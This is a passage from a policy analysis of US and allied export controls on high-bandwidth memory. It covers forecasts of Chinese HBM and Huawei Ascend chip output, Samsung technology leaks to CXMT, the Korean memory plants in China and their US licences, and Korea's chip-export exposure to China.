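China had used most of the reserve by the end of 2025. In a 2026 study of Huawei's AI chips, the research institute Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of the reserve, or 10.4 million stacks. It estimates that Huawei used about 7.6 million of these on two generations of Ascend chips, including stacks lost in faulty packages. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs, and Epoch AI expects them to run out during 2026. After that, the number of Chinese accelerators with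 fast memory will depend mainly on how much of that memory Chinese factories can make.

### Forecasts of Chinese HBM production

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's largest DRAM maker and leads the country's HBM effort. Three forecasts of Chinese HBM output in 2026 look very different at first.

| Forecast | HBM in 2026 | AI chips | Stacks per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | About 2 million stacks (CXMT only) | 250,000 to 300,000 | 8 |
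| Grunewald and Akula, February 2026 | About 7 million stacks (all of China) | About 600,000 | 8 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 million stacks (all of China, derived) | 240,000 (Huawei only) | 4 |

Some of the difference comes from units. Grunewald and Akula write of 7 million "dies", but their estimate of 600,000 chips works only if they mean stacks, because they assume eight stacks per chip and a packaging yield of 70 percent (7 million × 0.7 ÷ 8 ≈ 600,000). Seven million single dies would make fewer than a million stacks, enough for about 77,000 chips.

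Epoch AI expects 240,000 chips of a newer type, the Ascend 950DT, in a version with four 24-gigabyte stacks, for a total of 960,000 stacks. It assumes that Huawei gets three-quarters of CXMT's output and all the output of XMC, which makes a tenth as much as CXMT. This implies 1.2 million stacks for all of China, or nearly 1.6 million if a fifth of the packages fail. Because these stacks are larger than the 16-gigabyte ones in the reserve, they hold as much memory as roughly 2 million of the older kind, so Epoch AI's estimate is close to that of Patel and colleagues.

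Grunewald and Akula's higher figure is harder to reconcile with more recent estimates of CXMT's HBM production. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that the company used only 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. They expect 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028. They also estimate only 35 percent of its HBM3 dies work and 70 percent of its stacks survive assembly, for an overall yield of about 25 percent.

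On the rough assumption that a wafer holds 500 dies, 175 of them work. These make 22 stacks of eight, of which 15 survive. At 30,000 wafers a month, CXMT would produce 5.4 million stacks a year, not far below Grunewald and Akula's figure. But CXMT will reach that rate only at the end of 2026, and Epoch AI allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished accelerator. Most of the increase will therefore appear in 2027, and 7 million stacks in 2026 looks much too high.

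The same calculation suggests that denial may last only until CXMT expands production. At 100,000 wafers a month, with no improvement in yield, CXMT would make 18 million stacks a year, more than the entire foreign reserve. It would need more wafers to make that many twelve-die stacks, and fewer if its yields improved.

Epoch AI compares Huawei with Nvidia through 2028, assuming that Huawei has only Chinese HBM. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 times to 9 times because its processors improve faster. Its total lead in computing power, the product of these two ratios, therefore falls only from about 200 times to about 100 times. By 2028, Huawei's weaker processors, which result mainly from controls on advanced chipmaking machinery, will hold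 it back about as much as its lack of HBM.

Epoch AI puts Nvidia's lead in total memory bandwidth lower, at 71 times in 2026 and 32 times in 2028. In its more speculative outlook to 2030, Huawei would produce only 12 to 18 percent as much computing power that year as Nvidia does in 2028, even if China's DRAM industry grew to 2 million wafers a month and used 30 percent of them for HBM.

### CXMT's HBM3E and Huawei's own memory

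In June 2026, Wang and colleagues reported that CXMT was still struggling to make HBM3 stacks of eight dies reliably and was having more trouble with stacks of twelve. They thought it increasingly likely that the company would skip HBM3 and go straight to HBM3E. At the end of October, Hess (2026) reported in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* that the company planned to begin HBM3E production with yields of 20 to 30 percent. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* describes production as already under way in small quantities.

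A company that had to compete with Samsung and SK Hynix would probably not start production at such yields. CXMT can, because its Chinese customers have no legal source of better HBM. But it would earn more from ordinary DRAM. Wang and colleagues calculate that a wafer of ordinary DRAM provides more than three times as many usable bits as a wafer of HBM. CXMT's operating margin reached about 70 percent in early 2026 on almost no HBM sales, and the prospectus for its share listing does not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues expect it to build HBM capacity anyway, because the Chinese government wants domestic AI chips and state investment funds own a large part of the company. The memory shortage of 2026 makes denial somewhat more effective by giving CXMT a good commercial reason to prioritize ordinary DRAM over HBM.

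Huawei announced in September 2025 that it would use memory of its own design. The first chip with this memory, the Ascend 950PR, has 128 gigabytes and a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, half the bandwidth of the older 910C. Epoch AI suspects the memory is closer to low-power LPDDR than to HBM. Huawei sells the 950PR for prefill, where bandwidth matters less.

The Ascend 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, is the version for generating text. It has up to 144 gigabytes of memory and 4 terabytes per second of bandwidth, about the same bandwidth as Nvidia's H100 of 2022 and a fifth of the current Rubin's. In the four-stack version, each stack must deliver 1 terabyte per second, compared with 1.2 for standard HBM3E. If the price is $20,000, as Epoch AI guesses, the 950DT would offer as much bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. Huawei has difficulty getting enough stacks to make many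 of them.

Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to close the bandwidth gap with custom HBM, since they do not have to wait for the industry to agree on each new standard. But Huawei's own target for the Ascend 970, planned for the end of 2028, is 14.4 terabytes per second, which is less than Rubin has now.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. It expects half to be 950PRs, which lack true HBM, 240,000 to use Chinese HBM, and 510,000 to use foreign HBM, mostly from the reserve. The 510,000 figure includes an allowance, which Epoch AI calls highly speculative, for HBM that has reached China illegally since the controls began.

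### Former employees and stolen know-how

A shipment of HBM supplies a fixed number of chips, but manufacturing knowledge improves everything a factory makes afterwards. If CXMT could raise the share of working HBM dies from 35 to 70 percent, it would double its output without buying more machines. By the calculation above, this would add 5.4 million stacks a year at the capacity CXMT expects to have at the end of 2026. Engineers who have solved yield problems at Samsung or SK Hynix would therefore be very valuable to it.

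The December 2024 rule covers both HBM stacks and the technology for making them, so a company needs an American licence to send either to China. The rule exempts "deemed" exports and re-exports, meaning disclosure to a foreign national in a country other than their own. For example, a Chinese engineer at a Korean company can learn the process without an American licence. If staff take such knowledge to a Chinese employer, Korean prosecutors are mainly responsible for acting.

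In the best-known case, Samsung's 18-nanometre DRAM process, which the company spent 1.6 trillion won (about $1.1 billion) developing, leaked to CXMT in 2016, the year CXMT began. *Memory technology leak worth tens of trillions of won* (Yoo, 2026) reports a prison sentence of six years and four months and cites estimates of tens of trillions of won in damage to the Korean economy. It also cites a survey in which 90 percent of South Koreans want tougher punishment for such leaks.

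Former Samsung employees have since said in court that CXMT used Samsung's technology. One, a former manager, had received a long sentence at his first trial for passing on the 18-nanometre process. On appeal in September 2026, he admitted wrongdoing for the first time and said that the process CXMT used was Samsung's, according to Chae's *“100% Samsung’s”* (2026). TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology* (2026) reports that an engineer named Jeon, who had worked at Samsung for almost three decades, testified that CXMT used leaked technology to skip years of research. CNews, a Russian technology site, reports in *Bold Chinese newcomer used technology stolen from Samsung* (2026) that an engineer who gave similar testimony was sentenced to seven years. Some of these reports may concern the same defendant, so they do not show how many people Korean courts have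 convicted.

SK Hynix has had leaks too. In August 2026 the Seoul High Court upheld an 18-month sentence for a former employee who gave secrets to Chinese companies while looking for work, including at Huawei's chip design unit. The secrets concerned image sensors for cameras (Wang, 2026, *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets*), so the case has no direct bearing on HBM.

CXMT also had legitimate sources of technology. Wang and colleagues trace its DRAM to Qimonda, a German company that went bankrupt in 2009. CXMT licensed a large set of Qimonda patents, says it obtained 2.8 terabytes of technical documents, and hired one of Qimonda's senior engineers as a consultant. It also recruited experienced people from American companies, and the city of Hefei paid for about 80 percent of the project's first phase. But the memory cell CXMT inherited from Qimonda was in the 46-nanometre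 class, several generations behind Samsung's 18-nanometre process, which fits the testimony that Samsung's process helped CXMT catch up. With only Qimonda's patents and Hefei's money, China might still have produced a DRAM maker, though probably a later and weaker one.

Harsher sentences cannot undo the damage from that leak, but Korean courts can still deter people from taking knowledge of HBM, where CXMT has more to learn. Wang and colleagues mention reports that dozens of Korean engineers have worked at CXMT. Most of what such engineers know is ordinary professional skill that they may legally take to a new job. A coalition could offer them better-paid work in allied countries, which might keep more of them from moving to China than the threat of prison does.

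Korean companies also sell chipmaking equipment. CSIS considers South Korea a possible source of replacements for some American deposition tools, which lay down thin films on a wafer. The US product rules restrict such sales, but Korean controls and inspections would make the rules harder to evade. The benefit is uncertain because CXMT also stockpiled equipment. Grunewald and Akula cite an estimate that CXMT has enough for HBM production through 2026 or 2027.

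### Whether denial buys time

Patel and colleagues argue that the controls have worked very well. In September 2025 they calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with enough HBM, but that a lack of it would limit production to about 300,000. The first figure overstates what the controls prevented. Five million 910Cs need 40 million stacks of HBM, almost as many as the roughly 47 million needed for the 5.9 million accelerators that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell in 2026. Even without the controls, Huawei could not have bought that much during a worldwide shortage.

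Their forecast for Huawei was also too low. They were roughly right about Chinese HBM, but Huawei will probably make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. It can do so because it still had foreign HBM stacks and designed a chip that does not need HBM. Restricting China's HBM supply has not stopped Huawei from expanding, but it has forced the company to accept worse chips. Half of this year's Ascends have only half the memory bandwidth of last year's model. The Chinese government evidently sees this as a problem. According to Patel and colleagues, it asked Washington in trade talks to relax the controls on HBM, but did not ask for more access to Taiwanese chip production or to lithography machines.

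The main objection to denying China this technology is that it helps China's own industry. Wang and colleagues believe that Chinese accelerator companies would still choose Korean HBM if they could get it, so CXMT owes much of its HBM market to the controls. Epoch AI describes a similar effect in software. Huawei's programming tools are years behind Nvidia's, but if Chinese AI developers have to use Ascend chips, they will find faults in the tools and help Huawei fix them. Each improvement would attract more users.

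This has happened only slowly so far. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but failed to complete a run and went back to Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI. China also wanted its own memory industry long before the controls. Hefei began funding CXMT in 2016, eight years before BIS restricted HBM, and kept funding it through almost a decade of losses. If the allies lifted the controls now, Beijing would be unlikely to stop supporting CXMT, because it would expect the controls to return. Chinese companies would get better memory immediately, while China's memory makers would lose only some of their customers.

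American policy tries to limit the side effect by selling China some finished accelerators while withholding the memory. According to Grunewald and Akula, the reasoning is that Chinese companies that can buy an H200 have less need of Huawei, and the HBM controls keep Huawei's chips inferior. But every H200 sold to China includes the bandwidth that the HBM rule is supposed to deny. If sales became large, strict Korean enforcement would still hurt Huawei but would do little to limit the computing power available to Chinese AI developers.

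The evidence favours denying China Korean memory and know-how for a limited time. Denial encourages Chinese companies to develop substitutes, but they need several years to make them in quantity, and until then they have much less high-bandwidth memory (HBM) than they want. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei obtained foreign HBM equal to ten times its domestic supply in 2028, its output would rise from just under 1 million H100-equivalents (each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100) to about 11 million, which would still be only 11 percent of Nvidia's output. Denial therefore matters much less to a coalition that cares only about staying ahead than to one that worries about what China could do with eleven times as many chips, for example in cyberattacks or weapons research.

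The value of denying China HBM also depends on when the most important advances in AI come. If they come before 2028, the allies gain a lot from delaying Chinese HBM by two or three years, and a new Korean commitment would be most useful in 2027. In the 2030s China will probably make most of the HBM it needs. Korean engineers' knowledge of newer generations may then be worth more to Chinese companies than HBM stacks.

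## The Korean memory plants in China and the US licences they run on

Samsung and SK Hynix make their leading HBM in Korea but much of their other memory in China. The plants in China run on American machines, so the US government could make them decline over time by withholding equipment. The Chinese government could close them. Either government might use that power to influence the companies or the South Korean government.

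### Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian

The companies have three main fabs in China.

| Plant | Owner | Product | Technology in late 2026 | Share of the owner's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi'an | Samsung | NAND | About 200 layers, moving to 286 | 30 to 40% of its NAND |
| Wuxi | SK Hynix | DRAM | No EUV lithography on site | Nearly half of its DRAM in 2022 |
| Dalian | SK Hynix | NAND | 192 layers, moving to 240 | 40 to 45% of its NAND |

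Xi'an makes about 40 percent of Samsung's NAND, according to *Samsung and SK Hynix pursue advanced NAND production at Chinese plants* (Kwon, 2026), a Korean account of a Reuters report. TrendForce estimates 30 to 35 percent, as cited in *Samsung plans to raise Xi'an V9 flash capacity to 50,000 wafers a month* (Phoenix New Media, 2026). The share was about 40 percent in 2022, so it has fallen only a little, if at all. Wuxi's share of SK Hynix's DRAM is probably lower than in 2022, because the company makes its HBM, the fastest-growing part of its DRAM business, in Korea.

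SK Hynix agreed in 2020 to buy Intel's Dalian plant and solid-state drive business for $9 billion. It took control of the plant shortly before Washington restricted the equipment the plant needs, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). Solidigm, SK Hynix's American subsidiary, gets all its NAND from Dalian.

None of these plants makes leading HBM. Two of them make NAND, which HBM does not contain, and the companies use China mainly for what The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, calls "traditional memory chips". Samsung and SK Hynix could keep making HBM4 in Korea even if all three plants closed.

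The plants still matter to AI data centres, which also need ordinary memory and storage. If Wuxi makes 40 percent of SK Hynix's DRAM, closing it would remove roughly a tenth of the world's supply, judging by the company's recent share of DRAM revenue. Memory makers could then shift capacity from HBM to ordinary DRAM. Phoenix New Media reports that Samsung had 35 percent of the world market for data-centre drives in the second quarter of 2026 and SK Hynix 21 percent. TrendForce expects such drives to use 57 percent of all NAND in 2027, up from 45 percent in 2026. A coalition that lost the Chinese plants could still build accelerators, but it would pay more for the servers and storage around them.

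### Why a fab needs new tools, parts and servicing

Chipmaking machines wear out with use. An etching tool, for example, cuts holes in a wafer with plasma, an electrically charged gas that also eats away at the inside of the tool. Fabs therefore keep needing replacement parts from the toolmaker, along with software updates and engineers who can diagnose faults. The Korean plants in China depend mainly on two American suppliers, Applied Materials and Lam Research, according to bangkokbiznews' *Samsung and SK Hynix may have to turn to Chinese chipmaking equipment* (2026), a Thai account of Reuters reporting.

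Because every wafer goes through hundreds of steps, the failure of one type of machine can stop a whole production line. SK Hynix's dispute with Hanmi over service engineers shows how quickly this can become urgent. A stock of spare parts would help for a while, but a fab without any outside servicing would probably start losing output within months.

A fab that gets parts but no new tools declines more slowly than one that gets neither. NAND makers reduce their costs by building more layers of memory cells on each wafer, which requires etching very deep, narrow holes through the whole stack. Etching equipment is therefore central to Samsung's plans for Xi'an, according to Zhao's *Samsung and SK Hynix add NAND capacity in China*.

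Samsung's ninth-generation NAND, V9, has 286 layers, compared with 236 in V8, and stores 50 percent more data. If a wafer of each cost the same to process, V9 would cut the cost per bit by a third. The real saving is smaller because extra layers require extra processing, but a plant that could not switch to V9 would still be at a serious disadvantage.

Dalian already has this problem. It makes chips with 192 layers, while its Chinese competitor Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) makes 232-layer chips in volume and 294-layer chips in small quantities. YMTC's share of the Chinese NAND market rose from 28 percent in 2025 to 38.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the research firm Omdia. Samsung's fell from 36 to 33.5 percent and SK Hynix's from 20 to 17 percent. Phoenix New Media's *Samsung and SK Hynix upgrade Chinese plants to make more advanced flash chips* (2026) attributes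 the losses to American restrictions on refitting the plants. Those restrictions are probably not the only cause, since YMTC was also improving its technology.

High memory prices made old technology less of a disadvantage during most of 2026, but that may be ending. NAND prices fell in November, and TrendForce expects supply to exceed demand in 2027, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). When prices fall, the plants with the highest cost per bit are the first to lose money.

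### From a blocked machine to annual licences

American restrictions on the Korean plants began in 2021. That year the United States stopped SK Hynix from installing an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in Wuxi, according to *Anticipating a U.S.-South Korea Semiconductor Alliance*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on wafers. EUV light has a very short wavelength, so it can print in one exposure what older machines need several to print. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines. American officials feared that China would steal the technology and use it to modernise its military. By 2022 SK Hynix was worried that Wuxi might not stay profitable without the upgrade.

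In October 2022, BIS restricted exports of American equipment to all advanced chip plants in China. For memory, this meant plants making NAND with 128 or more layers, or DRAM with a half-pitch (half the distance between repeating circuit features) of 18 nanometres or less. The rules had no general exception for foreign-owned plants, but BIS gave the Korean companies a one-year waiver so they could keep equipping theirs.

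In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the waiver with validated end user (VEU) status, which had no fixed end date. BIS created the VEU programme in 2007 and describes how it works in *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025). A committee with members from the State, Defense, Energy and Commerce departments, among others, approves a particular plant and a list of items. Suppliers can then ship those items to that plant under a general authorisation, without applying for a licence each time. This let the Korean companies plan several years ahead.

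BIS ended the arrangement in a rule it announced on 29 August 2025, which took effect on 31 December. The Commerce Department called the old status a "Biden-era loophole". The rule took that status away from Samsung's Xi'an company, SK Hynix's Chinese company and the Dalian company, which was still listed under Intel's name. BIS did not have to consult the public first. It estimated that the change would lead to 1,000 more licence applications a year and 495 more hours of paperwork, or about half an hour per application. The estimate leaves out the larger burden on the companies, which is the uncertain wait for a decision.

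The legal text only deletes the three names from a list and contains no standard for granting or refusing licences. The Commerce Department announced its licensing policy in a separate statement that August. As Kwon summarises it, BIS would approve equipment for running the existing plants but not for expanding their capacity or upgrading their technology. Because this is a statement of intent, BIS can loosen or tighten the policy without changing any regulation.

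At the end of December 2025, just before their validated end-user (VEU) status expired, the US government gave Samsung and SK Hynix annual licences for 2026. These let suppliers send certain equipment and technology to their plants in China, up to fixed quantities. The companies avoided an immediate interruption, but they now need a new decision from Washington every year.

### The upgrades of 2026

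The distinction between running a plant and upgrading it has been less strict in practice than the 2025 statement suggests. Both companies confirmed in October 2026 that they were upgrading their Chinese NAND plants and said they were coordinating the work with Washington, according to Kommersant (2026).

Samsung is converting lines in Xi'an to V9. Reuters' sources gave targets of 5,000 wafers a month in December 2026 and 40,000 a year later. Korean press reports put current V9 capacity at about 10,000 wafers a month and the target at 50,000 by November 2027. *Samsung may increase its NAND production to meet AI data center demand* (Shaik, 2026) also reports a fivefold increase. The sources disagree about how far Samsung has got but agree that most of the conversion will happen in 2027.

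Samsung says it is neither expanding capacity nor building new facilities. That may be true of its wafer capacity, because it is converting existing lines, but its output measured in data will rise, since 40,000 V9 wafers hold as much as 60,000 V8 wafers. The Korean reports also describe a new metal-plating line in an empty clean room in Xi'an, which looks more like expansion than maintenance. American officials could reasonably classify the same project as continued operation, an upgrade or an expansion, so the companies cannot be sure what the policy allows.

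In Dalian, SK Hynix plans to move from 192-layer chips to chips with at least 240 layers. Its US permission reportedly covers up to 240, and it may ask for approval to develop chips with more than 300. It also wants more American tools to fill empty clean-room space. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, told the company in late October that he did not want to let more American tools into China to upgrade or expand capacity, according to a source cited by AsiaOne. The department had not formally refused the request, which SK Hynix had tied to a plan to build NAND plants in New York. It had still not granted the licences on 4 December, when news came that the company had dropped that plan.

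Washington thus seems to be allowing some conversion of existing lines while withholding machines for new ones. Reuters could not determine how much of the upgrade equipment was covered by US licences. Some of it may come from suppliers outside the United States, so the upgrades do not prove that BIS has abandoned its stated policy.

SK Hynix would also need the Treasury to waive American restrictions on outbound investment before it could buy the tools for Dalian. Treasury officials reportedly said they would wait to see what the Commerce Department did.

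Upgrading the plants takes longer than the annual licences last. The conversion of Xi'an began in the first half of 2026 and is due to finish at the end of 2027, so it will need permission under at least two licences. According to Zhao, Samsung planned to order additional etching equipment by the end of 2026 and install it in the second half of 2027, so it has to commit money before it knows what the next licence will permit. Even so, Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* that Samsung and SK Hynix are increasing their spending on equipment for the plants through 2027, so they evidently expect Washington to keep allowing the plants to operate.

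### Trials of Chinese tools

As a precaution, the Korean companies have spent about two years testing etching machines from AMEC, a Shanghai toolmaker, for use in their Chinese plants. By August 2026 they had not used the machines in volume production. Bangkokbiznews reports that the companies worry Washington might eventually restrict parts and maintenance for the Western machines they already have.

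AMEC is a plausible supplier because YMTC already uses its machines. Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights says Chinese tools cost 20 to 30 percent less than comparable foreign ones. Chinese toolmakers remain far behind in lithography but have narrowed the gap in etching, thin-film deposition and wafer cleaning. Deutsche Bank expects them to take 25 to 30 percent of China's $28 billion market for wafer equipment in 2026, or almost 40 percent excluding lithography.

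Replacing American tools would still be slow. A memory maker has to requalify its process on each new machine, and a small difference in the shape of the etched holes can ruin the yield. The companies also have to consider intellectual property and how Washington would react. A plant that installed a few AMEC etchers would still depend on American suppliers as long as other steps needed American machines.

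Widespread use of Chinese tools in the plants would harm a coalition in two ways. American controls would have less effect on the plants, and Beijing could put pressure on them by restricting Chinese parts and servicing. AMEC would also learn from working with two of the world's best memory makers, and it could use that experience to improve the machines it sells to their Chinese competitors. Korean know-how could then reach China even if no Korean engineer changed jobs.

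American toolmakers also have a stake in this. Applied Materials had $8.53 billion of sales in China in its 2025 financial year, 30 percent of its total. Each Korean line that switched to AMEC would reduce American revenue and influence.

### The proposed ban on servicing and the licences for 2027

The companies' concern is realistic, because Congress is considering a ban on servicing. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would require allied countries to match American controls on chipmaking equipment for China or face American controls on their own tools. It would also end repairs, software updates and training for machines already installed in Chinese factories, according to *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026).

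Most of the public dispute has been about ASML, which could lose up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, has called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable". But the Korean plants could lose more if the ban applied to them, because a fab without servicing would eventually have to stop, while ASML would lose only some of its customers.

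Supporters want to add the MATCH Act to the annual defence act, which Congress almost always passes. Cooper and Burke (2026) note in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 defence act by mid-October. In early December, Ko (2026), in *Samsung and SK face burden on Chinese plants from US MATCH Act*, thought the MATCH Act could pass before the end of the year. Ko considers an exemption clause decisive for Samsung and SK Hynix. Without one, they would suffer along with the Chinese companies the bill is meant to hold back, but an exemption might even benefit them, because the ban would slow down YMTC and CXMT while the Korean companies' plants kept running.

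In early November SK Hynix was still negotiating a 2027 licence for the equipment needed to maintain its Dalian plant, separately from its request for expansion. A decision in the last days of December would not be unusual, since the 2026 licences came equally late. Washington has little reason to refuse maintenance licences altogether, because that would contradict its 2025 statement and reduce the supply of memory. The companies have more reason to worry about what quantities the licences will allow and whether they will cover the rest of the conversion work.

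### Whether Beijing holds the plants hostage

The plants are exposed because they are on Chinese territory, as critics of closer ties with Korea can point out. The Chinese authorities could cut off their electricity, delay their imports at customs, refuse visas to Korean engineers or send in inspectors. The owners could not move the buildings, and moving the machines would take a long time even if Beijing allowed it.

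But Beijing could use the plants as hostages only if it could credibly threaten to close them, and closing them would hurt China too. Samsung and SK Hynix still supply half of the Chinese NAND market, and Chinese electronics companies would have trouble replacing so much memory at once. Other foreign manufacturers would wonder whether their own factories were safe. The potential harm to China is shrinking as YMTC and CXMT grow, so the threat, which would be hard to believe in 2026, could be more credible by 2030.

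China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, responded to the loss of VEU status by saying the American decision was "driven by selfishness" and would harm the stability of global supply chains. It urged Washington to reverse the decision and promised "necessary measures" to protect the rights of Chinese enterprises, but it did not threaten the Korean plants or ask anything of Seoul.

That is only weak evidence of restraint. The revocation was an American measure that hurt Korean companies, so Beijing had no reason to punish them for it and could present itself as the defender of their business in China. A better test would be how Beijing reacts when Seoul does something China opposes, such as joining a project to build frontier AI without China.

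Korea's stake in the plants is large but limited. SK Hynix agreed to pay $9 billion for Dalian and the drive business, only slightly more than its estimated HBM revenue in the third quarter of 2026. While DRAM is scarce, losing Wuxi would hurt the company much more than losing Dalian. But if the Korean government had to choose between the plants in China and access to American tools and customers for HBM, it would have strong economic reasons to give up the plants. Beijing would probably get more from a threat by asking for something small, such as a delay or an abstention, than by trying to make Korea leave the coalition.

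American policy affects how much leverage the plants give Beijing. If Washington blocked all upgrades, the plants would become obsolete and Beijing would have less to threaten, but the Korean companies would bear the whole cost. The upgrades now under way increase Beijing's leverage. By the end of 2027, Samsung's Xi'an plant will be a modern one making storage for AI data centres, and the company will have more to lose there than it does today.

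### Whether Washington holds a lever

Washington's power over the plants is easier to demonstrate because Washington has already used it. It kept EUV machines out of Wuxi, ended an open-ended authorisation with four months' notice and has held up SK Hynix's expansion in Dalian. It could also do great harm to the companies' fabs in Korea, but that would cut off the HBM that American AI companies need. The plants in China are a more practical target because pressure on them doesn't reduce the supply of HBM.

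A total cutoff would still hurt the United States by making memory and storage more expensive for American buyers and giving YMTC many of the lost sales in China. Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, stresses American dependence on Korea. That dependence is a good reason to doubt that Washington would close the plants, but it has not stopped American officials from limiting their growth. Washington has strong control over the plants' expansion, because a delay does the United States little harm, but weaker control over their daily operation, because stopping it would create a shortage for American customers.

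Washington also has difficulty offering a reliable reward for compliance, and a threat works best when the other side believes that complying will end it. Kessler opposed the Dalian expansion, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly seemed eager to reach a deal. A member of a congressional commission on China told Reuters that nothing would happen without White House approval. Even a company that satisfied all of them would get a licence for only one year, and Congress could override that licence by banning servicing.

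This uncertainty encourages the companies to test Chinese tools, which would gradually weaken American control. A multi-year licence covering maintenance but not expansion would give them less reason to switch. It would also give Washington something valuable to withdraw if Korea broke its commitments.

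## China as a customer and as a source of retaliation

Samsung and SK Hynix would be exposed to China even if they owned no plants there, because China is one of their largest markets. Money invested in a Chinese plant is hard to recover, and Samsung raised its investment in Xi'an by 67.5 percent in 2025, according to TrendForce's *Memory Giants’ China Investments Soar in 2025* (2026). If a Chinese customer cancels an order, however, the chipmaker can sell the chips to someone else, and its loss depends on demand from other buyers.

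### Where Korean chips go

Chips made up nearly 52 percent of South Korea's exports in November 2026, according to Korea Pro's *South Korea’s AI export boom begins to spread beyond semiconductor makers* (2026). The regional economic monitor AMRO (2026) puts their share for 2025 at 24.4 percent. Several measures of China's share of these chip exports conflict with one another.

The Bank of Korea, the country's central bank, published a study on 30 November 2026 of AI-related exports, which include memory chips and computer storage. *Korea's chip exposure to US tech giants deepens* (Im, 2026) reports the study's main results. *AI redraws the chip map* (Park, 2026) describes an earlier study by the bank that covers all chips. The August 2026 figure comes from Korean government trade data in *Half of exports are chips, and half of those go to China* (Kwon, 2026).

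| Exports | Period | To China | To Taiwan | To the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related goods | 2023 | 33.3% | 8.0% | 9.8% |
| AI-related goods | Year to June 2026 | 26.8% | 14.8% | 15.8% |
| All chips | 2022 | 53.1% | 9.0% | – |
| All chips | 2025 | 40.3% | 19.9% | – |
| All chips | August 2026 | 52.3% (with Hong Kong) | – | – |

China's share fell until 2025 mainly because Korea began sending large quantities of HBM to Taiwan for packaging. Taiwan's share of Korea's memory-chip exports rose from 6.6 percent in 2022 to 28.6 percent in 2025. The August figure is weak evidence of a reversal because it counts Hong Kong with China and covers only one month. It probably also reflects this year's steep rise in the price of ordinary DRAM, which Chinese customers can still buy legally.

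Korea has more money at stake in China than it did in 2023, even though China's share of its AI-related exports has fallen. Pan (2026), in *Korea's AI-related exports jump about 305 percent in three years*, cites the Bank of Korea's estimate that these exports will reach about $600 billion in 2026, compared with $148 billion in 2023. China's 33.3 percent share was worth about $49 billion in 2023. If its share for the whole of 2026 is 26.8 percent, it will be worth about $161 billion, more than three times as much.

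### Shipments and customers

Customs statistics record where a chip goes first, which is often not where the buyer is. Over the past year, Taiwan received 50 percent of the memory that SK Hynix exported from its Korean sites at Icheon and Cheongju, and China and Hong Kong received 41 percent, according to Im. That leaves at most 9 percent for direct shipments to the United States, yet the country accounted for 69 percent of SK Hynix's revenue in 2025.

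The company's half-year report, which Kwon (2026) summarises in *SK Hynix's first-half US sales reach 84.6 trillion won*, gives newer figures. In the first half of 2026, 64.1 percent of revenue came from the United States, 24.6 percent from China and 8.6 percent from the rest of Asia, which includes Taiwan. Although half of the exports go to Taiwan, Taiwanese customers therefore account for at most 8.6 percent of revenue. Most of the HBM in those exports goes into accelerators that American companies have ordered.

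The gap between China's 41 percent share of SK Hynix's shipments and its 24.6 percent share of the company's revenue probably has a similar cause. Chinese factories assemble phones, computers and servers for foreign brands, and SK Hynix also has a packaging plant in Chongqing. Some of the chips then go on to the United States. Choi (2026), in *Korean chip export route shifts from China to ASEAN*, reports a Bank of Korea estimate that 17.0 percent of Korean chips bound for the United States go through China, compared with 18.6 percent through Southeast Asia. The shipment and revenue shares are only roughly comparable, because the revenue includes chips made in China and the shipments do not.

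Revenue is a better measure than shipments of what Beijing could take away by telling Chinese companies to stop buying. By revenue, SK Hynix is less exposed than its shipments suggest, but its exposure is growing. Its Chinese revenue rose 341 percent in a year, to 32.5 trillion won, and increased from 18.5 percent to 24.6 percent of its total revenue.

Samsung publishes less detail than SK Hynix about where it sells its chips. Its *Facts & Figures* gives the Americas 40 percent of the company's 2025 sales and "Asia and Africa", which has included China since the 2024 report, 30 percent. These figures also cover phones and televisions, which brought in more revenue that year than chips. The revenue of Samsung's American chip sales subsidiary is a better indication of its chip sales in the United States. The Asia Business Daily (2026) puts that revenue at 59.3 trillion won in 2025. This equals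 46 percent of the chip division's revenue, well below the 69 percent that SK Hynix gets from the United States. In April 2025 China was still the largest market for Samsung's chip exports, according to The Korea Times' *US regulations on China-bound chips to weigh on Samsung Electronics* (2025).

Samsung therefore probably depends more on Chinese customers than SK Hynix does, though its lead in HBM4 may be changing that. Its five largest customers in 2026 are Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Hong Kong Techtronics and Supreme Electronics, according to Park (2026), *Samsung's nine-month sales pass 500 trillion won*. The last two are distributors, so even a complete list of Samsung's direct customers would not show how much of its memory Chinese companies use.

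### What losing Chinese customers would cost

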